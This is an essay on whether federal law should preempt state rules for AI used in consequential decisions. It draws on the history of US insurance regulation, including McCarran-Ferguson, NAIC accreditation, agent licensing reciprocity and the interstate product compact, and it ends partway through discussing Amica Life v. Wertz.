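# Federal uniformity versus state experimentation in overseeing consequential AI decisions

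## Consequential decisions, preemption and who regulates insurance

American companies use software to screen job applicants, score loan applications, choose tenants, price insurance and review medical claims. States have written most of the rules for these uses. Rubenstein (2025) recounts in *Federalism & Algorithms* that Congress considered dozens of bills on artificial intelligence in 2023 and 2024 and passed none that regulated AI in the private market, while many states passed laws on its use in employment, housing, health care and insurance. Federal politicians now disagree about whether a national rule should replace state rules. Insurance offers a long record for judging that question. States have been its main regulators since the nineteenth century, and in 1945 Congress chose to leave regulation to them on certain conditions, although it had the power to take over.

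Suppose a nurse in Milwaukee applies online to insure her first house, and an underwriting program declines her within seconds, using her application and data about her credit and neighbourhood. Several laws bear on that refusal. Wisconsin's insurance commissioner enforces a state ban on unfair discrimination, which in insurance means treating people differently when their expected costs do not justify it, or on a ground the law rules out. If the program relied on her credit report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a notice saying so. If it avoided insuring homes in Black neighbourhoods, she may also have a claim under the federal Fair Housing Act, which a federal appeals court held in 1992 covers home insurance, in a case against an insurer over its conduct in Milwaukee. If a hospital's hiring software had turned her down for a job instead, federal and state employment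 law would apply in place of the insurance rules.

Both refusals are consequential decisions, meaning decisions that materially affect a person's access to work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, education or essential services, or the terms of that access. The company that built the underwriting program is its developer, and the insurer that used it on the nurse's application is the deployer. They are often separate firms in different states, so a rule that binds one may not apply to the other.

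### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law, and lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) divides it into two kinds. In express preemption, Congress states in the statute that it displaces state law. In implied preemption, judges infer this, either because federal regulation fills a whole field, such as nuclear safety, or because state law conflicts with federal law. A conflict exists when nobody can obey both laws or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

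The federal car safety statute shows both express and implied preemption. It expressly preempts a state standard for any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. It also contains a savings clause, a provision listing state laws that the federal act leaves standing. Under this clause, a manufacturer that meets the federal standards can still be liable at common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court agreed that the express clause did not block a lawsuit over a car without an airbag. But it held that the lawsuit was impliedly preempted, despite the savings clause, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. A savings clause in an AI bill might likewise fail to protect the state laws it lists.

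Federal statutes also differ in whether they let states set stricter rules. A floor sets minimum requirements and leaves stricter state laws in force (Duke University, 2022). The federal law on electronic fund transfers, for example, lets states give bank customers more protection than it does. A ceiling prevents states from adding to the federal requirements. The Federal Meat Inspection Act bars state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that this clause preempted California's additional rules for slaughterhouses, even though a slaughterhouse could have complied with both.

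Judges sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers unless it made that purpose clear. The Congressional Research Service finds that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since a 2016 decision the appeals courts have disagreed about whether it still applies to express preemption clauses. The wording of a statute therefore matters a great deal, though even careful wording leaves some doubt. Rubenstein notes that the absence of federal law cannot displace state law, so states may regulate AI until Congress does.

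The arguments over whether Congress should preempt state law are old and fairly stable. Supporters of preemption cite the cost of running a national business under many sets of rules and the expertise that federal agencies can concentrate. Opponents want states to have room to experiment, think voters have more control over state officials than federal ones, and value state courts as a way to compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect. Most of these claims are empirical, and insurance has been regulated long enough to test some of them.

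### How insurance stayed with the states

State control of insurance regulation traces back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869). In May 1866 Samuel Paul, a Virginia resident, became the local agent for several New York fire insurers. A Virginia law passed that February required insurers from other states, but not Virginia's own, to deposit between $30,000 and $50,000 in bonds with the state treasurer. Paul offered to meet every condition except the bonds, failed to get a licence, and sold a policy anyway. He was convicted and fined $50. His lawyers told the Supreme Court that insurance was interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate, and that if Virginia could impose such terms, every state could shut out every other state's traders. The Court disagreed. Justice Stephen Field wrote that issuing a policy "is not a transaction of commerce".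 He regarded a policy as a local contract, which took effect when the agent handed it over in Virginia.

For the next seventy-five years most people assumed that Congress could not regulate insurance. No case had decided that, since every case in the line concerned a state law and Congress had never tried to act. The states regulated insurance in different ways, most visibly over prices. Fire insurers often undercut one another until a large fire bankrupted the weakest and left their customers unpaid. After the Chicago and Boston fires of 1871 and 1872, insurers began in earnest to fix premiums together through boards and rating bureaus.

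Kimball and Boyce (1958), in *The Adequacy of State Insurance Rate Regulation*, trace two responses to the agreements. Twenty-three states had banned them by 1912, but insurers were good at evading the bans. In St. Joseph, Missouri, agents formed an "Underwriters' Social Club" whose secretary checked their daily reports against a common rate book. Kansas took the other approach in 1909, accepting that insurers would set prices jointly but giving its commissioner power to ensure that the prices were adequate and not excessive. By 1944 thirty-three states had some form of rate regulation, while fifteen had only a ban on combinations or nothing at all. Much of this regulation existed mainly on paper, and Kimball and Boyce judge that insurance pricing was still largely uncontrolled in the country as a whole.

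That year the Justice Department's case against one of the cartels reached the U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). The association's members, nearly 200 companies, wrote 90 per cent of the fire insurance that investor-owned insurers sold in six southern states. Prosecutors charged them with fixing premiums and agents' commissions and with boycotting anyone who dealt with outsiders, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The companies did not deny that the Act forbade such conduct, but argued that insurance was not commerce. Justice Hugo Black replied that only 18 of the companies had their head offices in the six states. Between 1931 and 1941 local agents there had collected $488 million in premiums, most of which went to offices elsewhere, and $215 million had come back to pay losses. The Court held that insurance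 sold across state lines was interstate commerce and that the Sherman Act applied to it.

The ruling left state regulation in place, but for a time it was unclear how much would survive. Insurers stopped paying state taxes, and state officials feared that their system might collapse. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, took a bill to Congress, according to the NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024). The House wanted to exempt insurers from antitrust law entirely, and the Senate wanted substantial federal oversight. A conference committee wrote the compromise that became the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945.

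For insurance, the Act reverses the ordinary rule of preemption, under which a general federal statute overrides a conflicting state law whether or not Congress had the industry in mind. The text in the U.S. Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023) provides that no act of Congress shall "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate the business of insurance, unless the federal act "specifically relates to the business of insurance". State law therefore prevails if the state passed it to regulate the business of insurance, the federal statute would impair it, and Congress did not aim the federal statute at insurance.

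When a federal and a state law do not conflict, both apply. The plaintiffs in the 1992 Milwaukee case could therefore rely on the Fair Housing Act, which is not an insurance statute. No Wisconsin law authorised insurers to refuse people by neighbourhood, so the federal ban impaired no state law. The judges added that Wisconsin could have defeated the claim by passing a law permitting the practice. By the same logic, a federal AI statute that never mentioned insurance would leave conflicting state insurance rules standing, though a single sentence naming insurance could override them.

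The protection also covers only "the business of insurance", which is narrower than everything an insurer does. In antitrust cases, the Supreme Court has considered whether a practice spreads policyholders' risk, whether it is integral to the relationship between insurer and policyholder, and whether it is confined to the insurance industry. *Trump's AI Order and McCarran Ferguson*, a note by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland published on JD Supra, concludes that underwriting, pricing and claims generally qualify. Mergers, marketing, employment and contracts with outside suppliers have often not qualified. On that reading, the program that refused the nurse a policy falls well within the protection, but software the same insurer used to reject her for a job would fall outside it.

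Congress also gave the states a deadline. It suspended the main antitrust statutes for insurance until January 1, 1948, and later moved the date to June 30 of that year. The suspension never covered agreements to boycott or coerce. After the deadline, the Sherman Act, the Clayton Act (another antitrust law) and the Federal Trade Commission Act would apply "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law". States that wanted to keep federal antitrust enforcers out therefore had about three years to regulate. Congress did not say how well they had to regulate, although President Roosevelt, on signing the bill, spoke of states that were effectively performing the task.

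In the opinion column *Regulating the Robots*, Hennosy (2025), a former NAIC employee, recalls that people at the time called the measure "The Moratorium Bill". It suspended federal law so that states could act, whereas the AI moratorium the House passed in 2025 would have suspended state law.

The states met the deadline by adopting model bills for fire and casualty insurance, drafted by a committee of insurers working with the NAIC. By 1950 every state and territory had adopted at least one of them. The bills followed Kansas's approach rather than the Sherman Act's, so insurers could go on setting rates together through bureaus, but the bureaus had to admit any insurer and submit to state supervision. Companies had to file their rates with the commissioner, who could reject any that were "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". That is still the standard for insurance prices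 in most states, and regulators now apply it to prices produced by predictive models.

None of this gave the states a permanent right to regulate insurance. Congress can legislate for insurance through any law that names it, and in 2021 it ended most of the antitrust exemption for health insurers over the NAIC's opposition. Federal antitrust law also applies to any part of the business that a state stops regulating. Hennosy correctly calls the states' authority "limited and contingent" and complains that today's regulators talk as if they owned it. State commissioners therefore have a reason to coordinate that regulators in other fields lack, because a visible failure could prompt Congress to step in.

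### What the NAIC can and cannot do

The NAIC's members are the chief insurance regulators of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The group began meeting in 1871, and one of the first things it produced was a common form for insurers' annual accounts. It collects data, trains examiners and drafts rules, much as a national regulator might, but it has no power to make law. Its rules bind insurers only in states that have put them into force.

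There are two main ways for that to happen: a model law or a model bulletin. A model law is offered to state legislatures, which may enact it, amend it or leave it alone. A model bulletin is guidance that a commissioner can issue without a new statute. It explains how existing statutes apply, and any force it has comes from them. A bulletin is quicker. The NAIC adopted one on insurers' use of AI in 2023, and 25 states had put it into effect by around the end of 2025, by Eversheds Sutherland's count.

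In 1947, Wisconsin's insurance commissioner thought the state's existing statute on fire insurance rates was better than the model bill backed by the NAIC. A deputy drafted an alternative that would have extended the old law to more kinds of insurance, tightened supervision of the bureaus and capped profits by formula. The legislature rejected it and passed the model bill with minor changes. Kimball and Boyce judged that the new law did not fundamentally strengthen the old one. Enforcement then rose and fell for other reasons. In 1950 the mayor of Milwaukee pressed for a hearing that led to a substantial revision of fire rates, but regulation then slackened again until late 1955. Car insurers' rates went through without public hearings because the department had too few people who could check the statistics.

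States that adopt the same model law can still apply it differently. In *Rate Regulation and the Casualty Actuary*, Hartman and Lange (1968) reviewed two decades of the model laws and found their administration no more uniform than their wording. One state might approve nearly everything, while another with a similar statute demanded elaborate filings and accepted only rates that fitted its own formula. The number of states that have adopted a model law is therefore a poor guide to what insurers must actually do, and the same caution applies to counts of states with AI rules.

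### The states as laboratories

The best-known argument for letting states differ comes from Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1932). Brandeis argued that one fortunate feature of a federal system is that a single state can, if its citizens wish, act as a laboratory and try new social and economic policies without putting the rest of the country at risk. The case concerned a 1925 Oklahoma law that declared the ice trade a public business and let a state commission refuse a licence to newcomers where existing plants already met demand. The New State Ice Company sued Liebmann, who was selling ice in Oklahoma City without a licence, and the Court sided with Liebmann.

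Brandeis was asking judges to hold back. People who quote the passage against preemption tend to overlook that whether Congress should hold back is a separate question. The passage also assumes that states are able and willing to experiment. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, object that states are short of money for experiments, can copy a neighbour's results without paying for their own, and have officials who often have stronger incentives to do other things. They argue that networks of outside organisations, such as interest groups, help states overcome these obstacles. If they are right, a difference between two states' laws does not by itself amount to an experiment.

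Taking the laboratory comparison seriously yields four tests for the cases that follow:

1. Did the states' rules differ in a way that someone could compare?
2. Did anyone measure the results?
3. Did other states learn from them?
4. Did the effects stay inside the state that chose the rule?

The early regulation of fire insurance prices passes some of these tests better than others. The rules clearly differed, with bans in some states and supervised bureaus in others, but uneven enforcement made the states harder to compare. There was also little measurement. The Justice Department surveyed the 43 states that had rating bureaus and concluded that about half of them left the public "virtually at the mercy" of the price-fixers, but it was prosecuting those same insurers and had an interest in the answer.

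States learned from one another to some extent. In 1911 a consultant who had worked for Kansas wrote to Wisconsin's governor, offering his services and complaining that the state's fire rates were too high. The legislature opened an inquiry four months later, and after two failed attempts Wisconsin passed a rate law in 1917. The near-universal adoption of the model bills in the 1940s is weaker evidence of learning, because legislators were working to a federal deadline. Kimball and Boyce think the legislators wanted, in varying proportions, to improve regulation, shelter insurers from antitrust law and protect their states' tax revenue.

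Insurance looks much less like the ice business on the fourth test. Justice Black observed in 1944 that policyholders in many states depend on one company's single pool of assets, so the head office's decisions about risks, prices and investments affect people far beyond its home state. If that state let the company run short of money, customers elsewhere could go unpaid.

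## Solvency rules and the accreditation of state regulators

An insurer is solvent when its assets are enough to pay the claims it owes. Its home state, where it is legally based, is mainly responsible for checking this. Other states where it sells policies rely heavily on the home state's work, because fifty inspections of the same accounts would be wasteful.

If the home state misses a problem and the insurer fails, guaranty funds spread the loss. Each state's fund pays residents what the insurer owed them, up to a limit, and collects the money from other insurers doing business there. If a badly supervised Tennessee company insures a family's home in Milwaukee and collapses before paying their fire claim, Wisconsin's fund pays the family and bills the other insurers in Wisconsin, which recover what they can from their customers. Tennessee had the jobs and taxes from the company's head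 office, but much of the loss from its poor supervision falls on people and companies in other states.

An insurer's failure can leave other insurers with large bills. In *Property and Casualty Insurance*, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, studied the failures of two insurers, Mission and Transit Casualty, in the 1980s. It reported that people in more than 30 states filed claims against them, and that by 1987 the states had charged other insurers over $233 million for one failure and $221 million for the other.

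### The failures of the 1980s

Between 1986 and 1992, 276 insurance companies became insolvent, according to GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (2001). A House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, investigated several of the largest and published its report, *Failed Promises*, in February 1990. *Insurance Regulation in the United States* (Randall 1999) quotes the report's list of what the failed companies had in common, including rapid expansion, prices far too low to cover claims, false reports and self-dealing. State regulators had not spotted these problems or corrected them in time.

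The subcommittee and the GAO also found that many states did little checking. Most relied on annual accounts that no independent party had verified. Inspectors visited only every three to five years, and half the states sent no actuaries with them. States required very little capital to open an insurance company, and the amount did not depend on the risks the company took on. On average, states spent about 5 per cent of their revenue from insurance premium taxes on regulating insurance.

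Some large life insurers then failed too. In *Insurer Failures*, Fogel (1992) testified for the GAO before Dingell's subcommittee that regulators had not acted quickly or forcefully enough in four of those cases. The Cato Institute's *Should Feds Regulate Insurance Company Solvency?* was skeptical of a federal solution. It called Dingell's report "sensational" and pointed out that the federal fund protecting bank deposits was itself likely to need a lot more money.

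Dingell introduced bills in 1992 and 1993 to set up a federal solvency commission. The 1993 bill's standards would have preempted state solvency rules for insurers operating across state lines, but would have left states in control of prices, policy wording and the treatment of customers. The threat lasted until Republicans won Congress in 1994 and Dingell lost his committee chairmanship.

### How accreditation works

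The NAIC began responding before *Failed Promises* appeared. It started discussing an accreditation programme in September 1988, four months after the congressional inquiry opened. It adopted standards for state insurance departments in June 1989 and began certifying departments against them a year later. Ohio's commissioner said openly that strong departments were the only way of "staving off the federal regulation".

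The NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026) describes the current procedure. A state must first have laws that meet 22 standards for ordinary insurers operating in more than one state. These standards require, for example, that independent accountants audit each insurer every year, that an actuary give an opinion on the money it has set aside for claims, and that a property insurer expose no more than 10 per cent of its capital to any single risk. For many of these standards, the state can enact the NAIC's model law or something "substantially similar". Further standards cover the state insurance department's staff, its financial analysis and inspections, and its vetting of new companies and owners.

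The department then assesses itself in writing, and NAIC lawyers check its statutes. A review team, usually of three to eight people, visits for three to five days to read files on selected insurers and interview staff. The NAIC pays the team, and the state may object to individual members. A committee of regulators from around the country considers the team's report in private and decides on accreditation, but it need not follow the team's advice. Accreditation lasts five years, with a lighter check each year. If a department falls short, the committee can put it on probation or suspend or revoke its accreditation. The state can appeal a suspension or revocation, and it stays accredited during the appeal.

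The NAIC cannot punish a state, so it sought to have insurers put pressure on states instead. In 1991 it added a model law on inspections to the list of laws required for accreditation. From January 1994, a state with this law could accept another state's inspection report only if the other department was accredited, or if examiners from an accredited department had either supervised the inspection or taken part in it and vouched for it under oath. Insurers based in an unaccredited state might therefore have to pay for extra inspections wherever they did business. Fogel (1993), in *Insurance Regulation*, explained that the NAIC expected those insurers to lobby their home states to seek accreditation. They could also move to an accredited state and take their jobs and taxes with them.

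Critics doubted that this would happen often. States already inspected large insurers jointly, and at least one examiner would usually come from an accredited department. Some unaccredited states also scheduled inspections just before the deadline to put off the problem.

### Risk-based capital

One of the required laws addressed the complaint that capital minimums ignored risk. An insurer's capital is its assets minus its debts, including expected claims, and it absorbs unexpected losses. A risk-based rule assigns a charge to each of the insurer's risks and uses those charges to calculate how much capital the insurer needs.

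The example below uses invented charges and adds them up, but the real formulas are much more detailed. The two insurers in the example each hold $10 million of capital and collect $20 million a year in premiums.

| | Cautious insurer | Risky insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds, charged at 1% | $50m, so $0.5m | $20m, so $0.2m |
| Shares, charged at 20% | none | $30m, so $6m |
| Car insurance premiums, charged at 15% | $20m, so $3m | none |
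| Medical liability premiums, charged at 40% | none | $20m, so $8m |
| Capital required | $3.5m | $14.2m |
| Capital held, as a share of that | 286% | 70% |

Both companies would have met a flat minimum of $2 million, but under the risk-based rule one of them is $4.2 million short. The rule also limits a regulator's freedom to delay, because the law requires specific corrective action depending on the capital level an insurer reports. This responded directly to the complaint that commissioners had acted too late. However, life insurers later avoided the capital rules by using captive reinsurers, affiliated companies that the standards did not then cover.

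### How the states joined

Florida and New York became the first accredited states in December 1990. Nine states were accredited by the end of 1991 and nineteen by the end of 1992. By August 2001, 47 states and the District of Columbia were accredited. Today all fifty states, the District, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands are.

Accreditation was easier to get at first than the NAIC implied. The review teams for Florida and New York each wrote half a page, and Florida had adopted some of the required rules by emergency procedure only weeks before its review. Fogel found that in seven of the ten states accredited in 1992, the review teams' own papers suggested that inspections did not generally follow the NAIC's handbook in areas crucial to solvency. Three of the ten had to pass another full review within a year, a condition the NAIC did not disclose to the public.

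The phrase "substantially similar" also caused trouble. After a parent company had drained its insurance subsidiaries to pay its own debts, the NAIC revised its model law on the dividends insurers can pay their parents. Under the revision, a property insurer would need a regulator's approval for any dividend above the lesser of 10 per cent of its capital and its annual income. The old version had used the greater of the two. For an insurer with $100 million of capital and $30 million of income, the change lowered the threshold from $30 million to $10 million.

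In 1991 the NAIC ruled that states had to copy the stricter wording exactly. After insurers, legislators and some regulators protested, it accepted eight alternatives. Six states that already had the stricter rule then adopted or considered looser wording that now qualified. A common minimum can lead strict states to loosen their rules as well as lax states to tighten theirs, even when it allows states to exceed it.

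New York was the most serious hold-out. It lost its accreditation in March 1993 because its legislature had missed the deadline to pass two newly required laws. One regulated agents who accept risks on an insurer's behalf, and the other regulated brokers of reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves). Guy Velella, chair of the state senate's insurance committee, had blocked both. He complained that the NAIC was usurping state sovereignty, introduced a bill to retaliate against states that penalised New York, and asked the Justice Department to investigate the NAIC under antitrust law.

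The NAIC told Congress that New York had "an excellent department" and that suspending it proved the programme's rigour. Randall thinks the remark cast doubt on what the programme was measuring. New York did not regain accreditation until September 2009 (Insurance Journal, *New York Earns Accreditation by Insurance Commissioners' Group*, 2009). Such a large insurance market went sixteen years without accreditation, so the threat of extra inspections was probably weak, at least against a big state.

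Accreditation seems to have mattered more in Washington State, which lost it in 1999 after NAIC reviewers found weaknesses in the state regulator's staffing, training and inspections (Rambeck, 2001, *Washington Regains NAIC Solvency Accreditation*). A new commissioner made regaining it his top priority and succeeded within six months of taking office.

### Did supervision improve?

The GAO counted 109 insurance company failures from 1993 to 2000, or about 14 a year, compared with about 39 a year from 1986 to 1992. NAIC officials gave accreditation part of the credit, but the GAO accepted only that several factors had probably contributed. The figures don't show whether accreditation helped. The earlier period includes the crisis that prompted the programme, so failures would probably have fallen anyway, and a national total does not separate states that joined early from those that joined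 late. A comparison of New York with accredited states during the sixteen years it remained outside the programme would be more informative.

The evidence that departments changed is firmer. Before the programme, states had adopted the NAIC's model solvency laws haphazardly, but by 2001 nearly all had a common set. State insurance departments employed 165 financial analysts in 1990 and 471 in 2000.

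But a department could have the right laws and still supervise badly. Starting in 1991, a trust bought seven small insurers in six states. The new owners sold each company's assets and gave the money to a sham broker, which sent monthly statements of bond trades that never happened. Investigators attributed the fraud to the financier Martin Frankel. It lasted until 1999 and took about $200 million. Four of the companies were based in Tennessee and Mississippi, which both won accreditation in 1994, during the fraud.

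The fraud was public knowledge by the time a team reviewed Tennessee again in February 2000. The team gave the department 4.24 out of 5 for reporting serious findings to its leaders and 1.54 for acting on them. Every item counted equally, so good marks for procedure nearly made up for the failure to act. Mississippi passed its review, but Tennessee averaged 2.98 on financial analysis, just below the pass mark of 3. The committee suspended Tennessee's accreditation in March and restored it in September.

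The NAIC objected that no system can catch every deliberate fraud immediately and that one company's case is a poor measure of a whole department. The GAO replied that this fraud had gone on for nearly eight years despite many warning signs, and that both states had admitted to wider weaknesses. It also saw a conflict of interest in the programme, because commissioners set the standards, run the departments under review and judge the results. Of 99 on-site reviews up to July 2001, two had led to suspension. The standards have since been extended to cover the vetting of people who want to buy an insurer, which the GAO had identified as a major gap.

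### A private association and state law

The NAIC is a private body, and Randall notes that the open-records and public rule-making laws that bind government agencies do not apply to it. In the mid-1990s it got nearly half its revenue from fees that insurers paid to file data, and less than 5 per cent from the states. Starting in 1992, State Farm refused to pay fee increases, and other companies also withheld money, complaining that the NAIC was spending it on work unrelated to solvency.

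Much of that work concerned market conduct, meaning how insurers sell policies and handle claims. In 1991 an NAIC subcommittee agreed to publish a draft that would have added market conduct and fourteen more model acts to the accreditation requirements, but the NAIC adopted none of it. A department can therefore win accreditation without showing that it protects customers from unfair refusals or prices. That would have to change for accreditation to cover AI rules.

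The law professor Daniel Schwarcz argues in *Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?* (2018) that the arrangement breaches state constitutions, which limit how far a legislature can delegate its powers. Many state insurance codes refer to the latest version of an NAIC manual. Schwarcz explains on Oxford Law Blogs (2018) that when the NAIC revises the manual, it also changes the law in those states, including how much capital insurers must hold. In 2025, for instance, the NAIC's accreditation committee adopted revised capital formulas and handbooks with immediate effect because the groups responsible had judged the changes insignificant. A new model law, by contrast, takes at least four years to become a standard and needs 60 per cent votes along the way. Schwarcz also objects that the NAIC uses accreditation to press legislatures into giving it this power.

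The usual reply is that any state may decline, since the NAIC cannot make law. Its president in 1996 stressed that other states, not the association, imposed the consequences of staying out. ThinkAdvisor's *Critics Blast NAIC State-Accreditation Program as Unconstitutional* (2018) reports that the NAIC also rejects Schwarcz's account of coercion as inaccurate.

States have resisted the NAIC's requirements. Vermont won accreditation in 1995 after the NAIC suspended a requirement the state had refused to meet. Vermont then passed a law making the NAIC report each year on its finances and justify every law it required. New York could tolerate the consequences of going without accreditation for sixteen years, but a small state whose insurers sell mostly elsewhere has more to fear from extra inspections and departing companies.

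Randall believes the states let the NAIC act like a national regulator only while Congress threatened to create a real one. As that threat faded after 1993, the NAIC postponed deadlines, loosened standards and stopped calling the inspection rule a sanction. However, states kept joining the accreditation programme, and the GAO found in 2001 that it had become more demanding since its early years.

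## Agent licences and the product compact

Accreditation let states rely on one another's inspections of insurers. But an agent who wanted to sell in ten states still needed ten licences, and an insurer that wanted to offer the same life insurance policy in all of them needed ten approvals. In the late 1990s Congress threatened to take licensing and policy approval away from the states. The states responded with reciprocal licensing laws for agents and a joint agency to approve policies.

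### A deadline for licensing agents

Before 1999, an agent or broker with customers in several states generally applied to each state separately and met each one's requirements. The NAIC (2023) acknowledges that this took agents, their firms and the state departments a good deal of time and money. A Milwaukee broker insuring a trucking company with depots in twelve states might have had to satisfy twelve departments.

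Congress addressed the problem in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, a law mainly about letting banks, insurers and securities firms combine. For agents' licences, the act used conditional preemption, meaning that a federal rule would displace state law only if the states missed a set standard by a deadline. At least 29 of the 56 jurisdictions represented in the NAIC had to reform their licensing laws by November 12, 2002. Otherwise, a new National Association of Registered Agents and Brokers (NARAB) would take over licensing from the states, as the GAO explained to Congress that year.

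A jurisdiction could qualify with either a uniform law or a reciprocal one, according to *Insurance Producer Licensing from NARAB* (2017) by the Council of Insurance Agents and Brokers, a trade group whose members wanted a national system. Under a reciprocal law, a state licenses any agent from another reciprocal state who proves that the home licence is valid and pays a fee. Reciprocity required less of legislators than uniformity because a state could keep its own exam and training rules for residents, but it had to stop imposing them on nonresidents and trust the other states' vetting.

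The deadline produced quick results. By June 2001, 25 legislatures had passed reciprocal laws and bills in another 11 states awaited a governor's signature, according to Insurance Journal's *NAII Notes Build in Momentum as 25 States Sign Producer Licensing Bills* (2001). Most of the laws closely followed an NAIC model. An NAIC working group then decided which states had passed the federal test, so regulators were again judging their own members. Insurance Journal's *States Praised for Reaching Reciprocity Goal for Producer Licensing* (2002) reported that the group certified 35 states, six more than the Act required, more than two months before the deadline.

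California, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania were not among them. PropertyCasualty360's *Agency Licensing Reform Battle Is Far From Complete* (2002) reported that these four states made up nearly 30 per cent of the market, and concluded that the states had met the letter of the Act but not its purpose. The design of the test explains much of this. Every jurisdiction counted equally, so Guam counted as much as California. The threat also applied to all jurisdictions collectively, so once 29 had qualified, the other 27 faced no consequence for missing the deadline.

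### The national body that Congress revived

In 2015, Congress repealed the provisions that had kept NARAB from coming into existence and established it outright, as the NAIC's *State Licensing Handbook* (2020) notes. Agents who joined could sell in any state. The new version gave state regulators a larger role than a federal takeover would have. PolicyRisk's *§6754 Board of Directors* (2026), a copy of the statute with a summary, shows that state insurance commissioners must hold eight of the board's thirteen seats. People with experience in licensing agents hold the other five. The president chooses all thirteen, subject to Senate approval, after asking the NAIC for names.

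NARAB could not begin work until it had a full board, and President Obama was still nominating members in July 2016 (ABA Banking Journal, *Obama Nominates Additional NARAB Board Members*, 2016). Nearly eight years later, Bartlett (2024) wrote in *NARAB at 25*, an article on CIAB's continuing campaign for the body, that it did "not yet exist as a functional entity", though she thought it was getting close. The board provisions were still in federal law in April 2026.

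In the meantime, agents have used the National Insurance Producer Registry (NIPR), an electronic service that the states built with the NAIC. According to NIPR's *Annual Report*, it handled 185.9 million transactions in 2025 and holds records on 9.2 million agents and firms. It makes applying to many states much easier, but each state still issues its own licence. Thirty-five jurisdictions changed their laws within three years because of the threat of a national licensing body. Nine years after Congress created that body, it had not licensed anyone.

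### One filing in place of many

Life insurers had a similar complaint about their policies. State regulators generally review a policy's wording before an insurer can sell it, so companies had to send the same document to dozens of departments. Banks and securities firms, which sold competing savings products under federal rules, could reach the national market sooner. Congress considered letting life insurers choose a federal charter instead of state regulation, as the Insurance Compact's *Position Statement 1-2022* (2022) recounts.

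The states had already tried a shared review service, but few insurers used it. An NAIC official told Congress in 2003 that differences in state laws were the main obstacle. A single office was of limited use if it still had to apply every state's rules, so the states decided to write common rules as well.

They did this through an interstate compact, a contract between states that each legislature enacts as law. The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact created a commission that gives each member state one seat, normally held by its insurance commissioner. The commission could start approving policies once 26 states had joined, or once its members accounted for more than 40 per cent of premiums. Alaska became the twenty-sixth member in May 2006, after what Insurance Journal (2006) described as three years of lobbying. Insurers submitted the first policies in June 2007.

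The compact covers life insurance, annuities (which pay a regular income, usually in retirement), disability income insurance and long-term care insurance, but not home or car insurance. The commission argues that the covered products suit common rules because people keep them for decades, including when they move, and because the risks of death and illness do not depend much on which state a person lives in.

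An insurer licensed in forty member states can send a new life policy to the commission, whose staff compare it with the commission's standard for that type of policy. If the policy complies, the insurer can sell it in all forty states. By the end of 2025 the commission had approved 15,770 products, according to the Insurance Compact's *2025 Annual Report*, which estimates that insurers would otherwise have needed about 559,600 separate state filings, or roughly 35 for each product. Insurers still pay the fees that each state would have charged, so joining costs a state no revenue.

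An insurer can still file a policy directly with a state instead of with the commission, and that state's own law then governs the policy.

### Adopting a standard and opting out

The Insurance Compact's *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact*, the text that member states enact, sets out how the commission makes a standard:

1. A management committee of up to fourteen members drafts the standard, consulting a committee of state legislators. The six member states with the largest premium volume have permanent seats, and medium-sized and small states share the other eight.
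2. The commission notifies the insurance committees of every member's legislature.
3. Two-thirds of the management committee must approve the draft.
4. Two-thirds of all members must then vote for it, with one vote each.
5. The standard takes effect ninety days later, or on a later date that the commission chooses.

A standard needs 32 votes from today's 48 members, so it can take effect in as many as 16 places whose representatives did not support it. Those states can opt out of a particular standard by passing a law or through a regulation issued by the commissioner. A commissioner who uses regulation must notify the commission within ten business days, start from the presumption that the standard would reasonably protect the state's residents, and make detailed findings that it would not. The standard applies until the opt-out takes effect, unless the commission agrees to suspend it in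 that state.

In 2025 North Dakota opted out of standards for group disability insurance, and Oregon opted out of standards for a type of annuity linked to a market index. States may also exclude all long-term care standards when they first join. Arizona had stayed out of those standards but passed a law in 2025 to opt in.

Long-term care insurance has caused the most serious dispute among the members. Insurers underestimated the cost of many older policies and have sought large premium increases from elderly customers, which makes the decisions politically sensitive. In December 2021 the commission voted to keep a rule allowing it to approve increases below 15 per cent, but a new South Carolina law required the state's own insurance director to rule on every request (ThinkAdvisor's *South Carolina Withdraws From Interstate Insurance Compact*, 2022). South Carolina had helped found the compact,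 and in May 2022 it became the first state to leave. Policies the commission had already approved remained valid there (Insurance Compact's *Filer Announcement*, 2022).

South Dakota joined the product compact in 2024, bringing the membership to 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. California, Florida, New York and South Carolina had not joined by the end of 2025.

The Insurance Compact advises insurers to allow 60 to 90 days for approval. An expedited service for experienced companies took an average of 11.5 business days in 2026 (Insurance Compact, 2026). The office closed the expedited queue for long periods in 2025, when it had an actuary position vacant and was receiving unusually complicated annuity filings. About twenty people now do work that dozens of departments used to do separately, so a single vacancy can delay new products across most of the country.

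### Amica Life v. Wertz

On January 28, 2014, Amica Life issued Martin Fisher of Colorado a ten-year, $500,000 life insurance policy that named Michael Wertz as beneficiary. The commission had approved the policy, which excluded death by suicide in the first two years, the longest period the commission's standard allowed. A Colorado statute barred life insurers from refusing to pay for suicide after the first year.

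Fisher died by suicide on March 12, 2015, just over thirteen months after the policy began. Amica refused to pay and asked a federal court to confirm that it owed nothing. The trial court ruled for Amica, finding "to its surprise" that Colorado's legislature could let an agency modify a statute. Wertz appealed, and the federal appeals court asked the Colorado Supreme Court whether state law allowed this.

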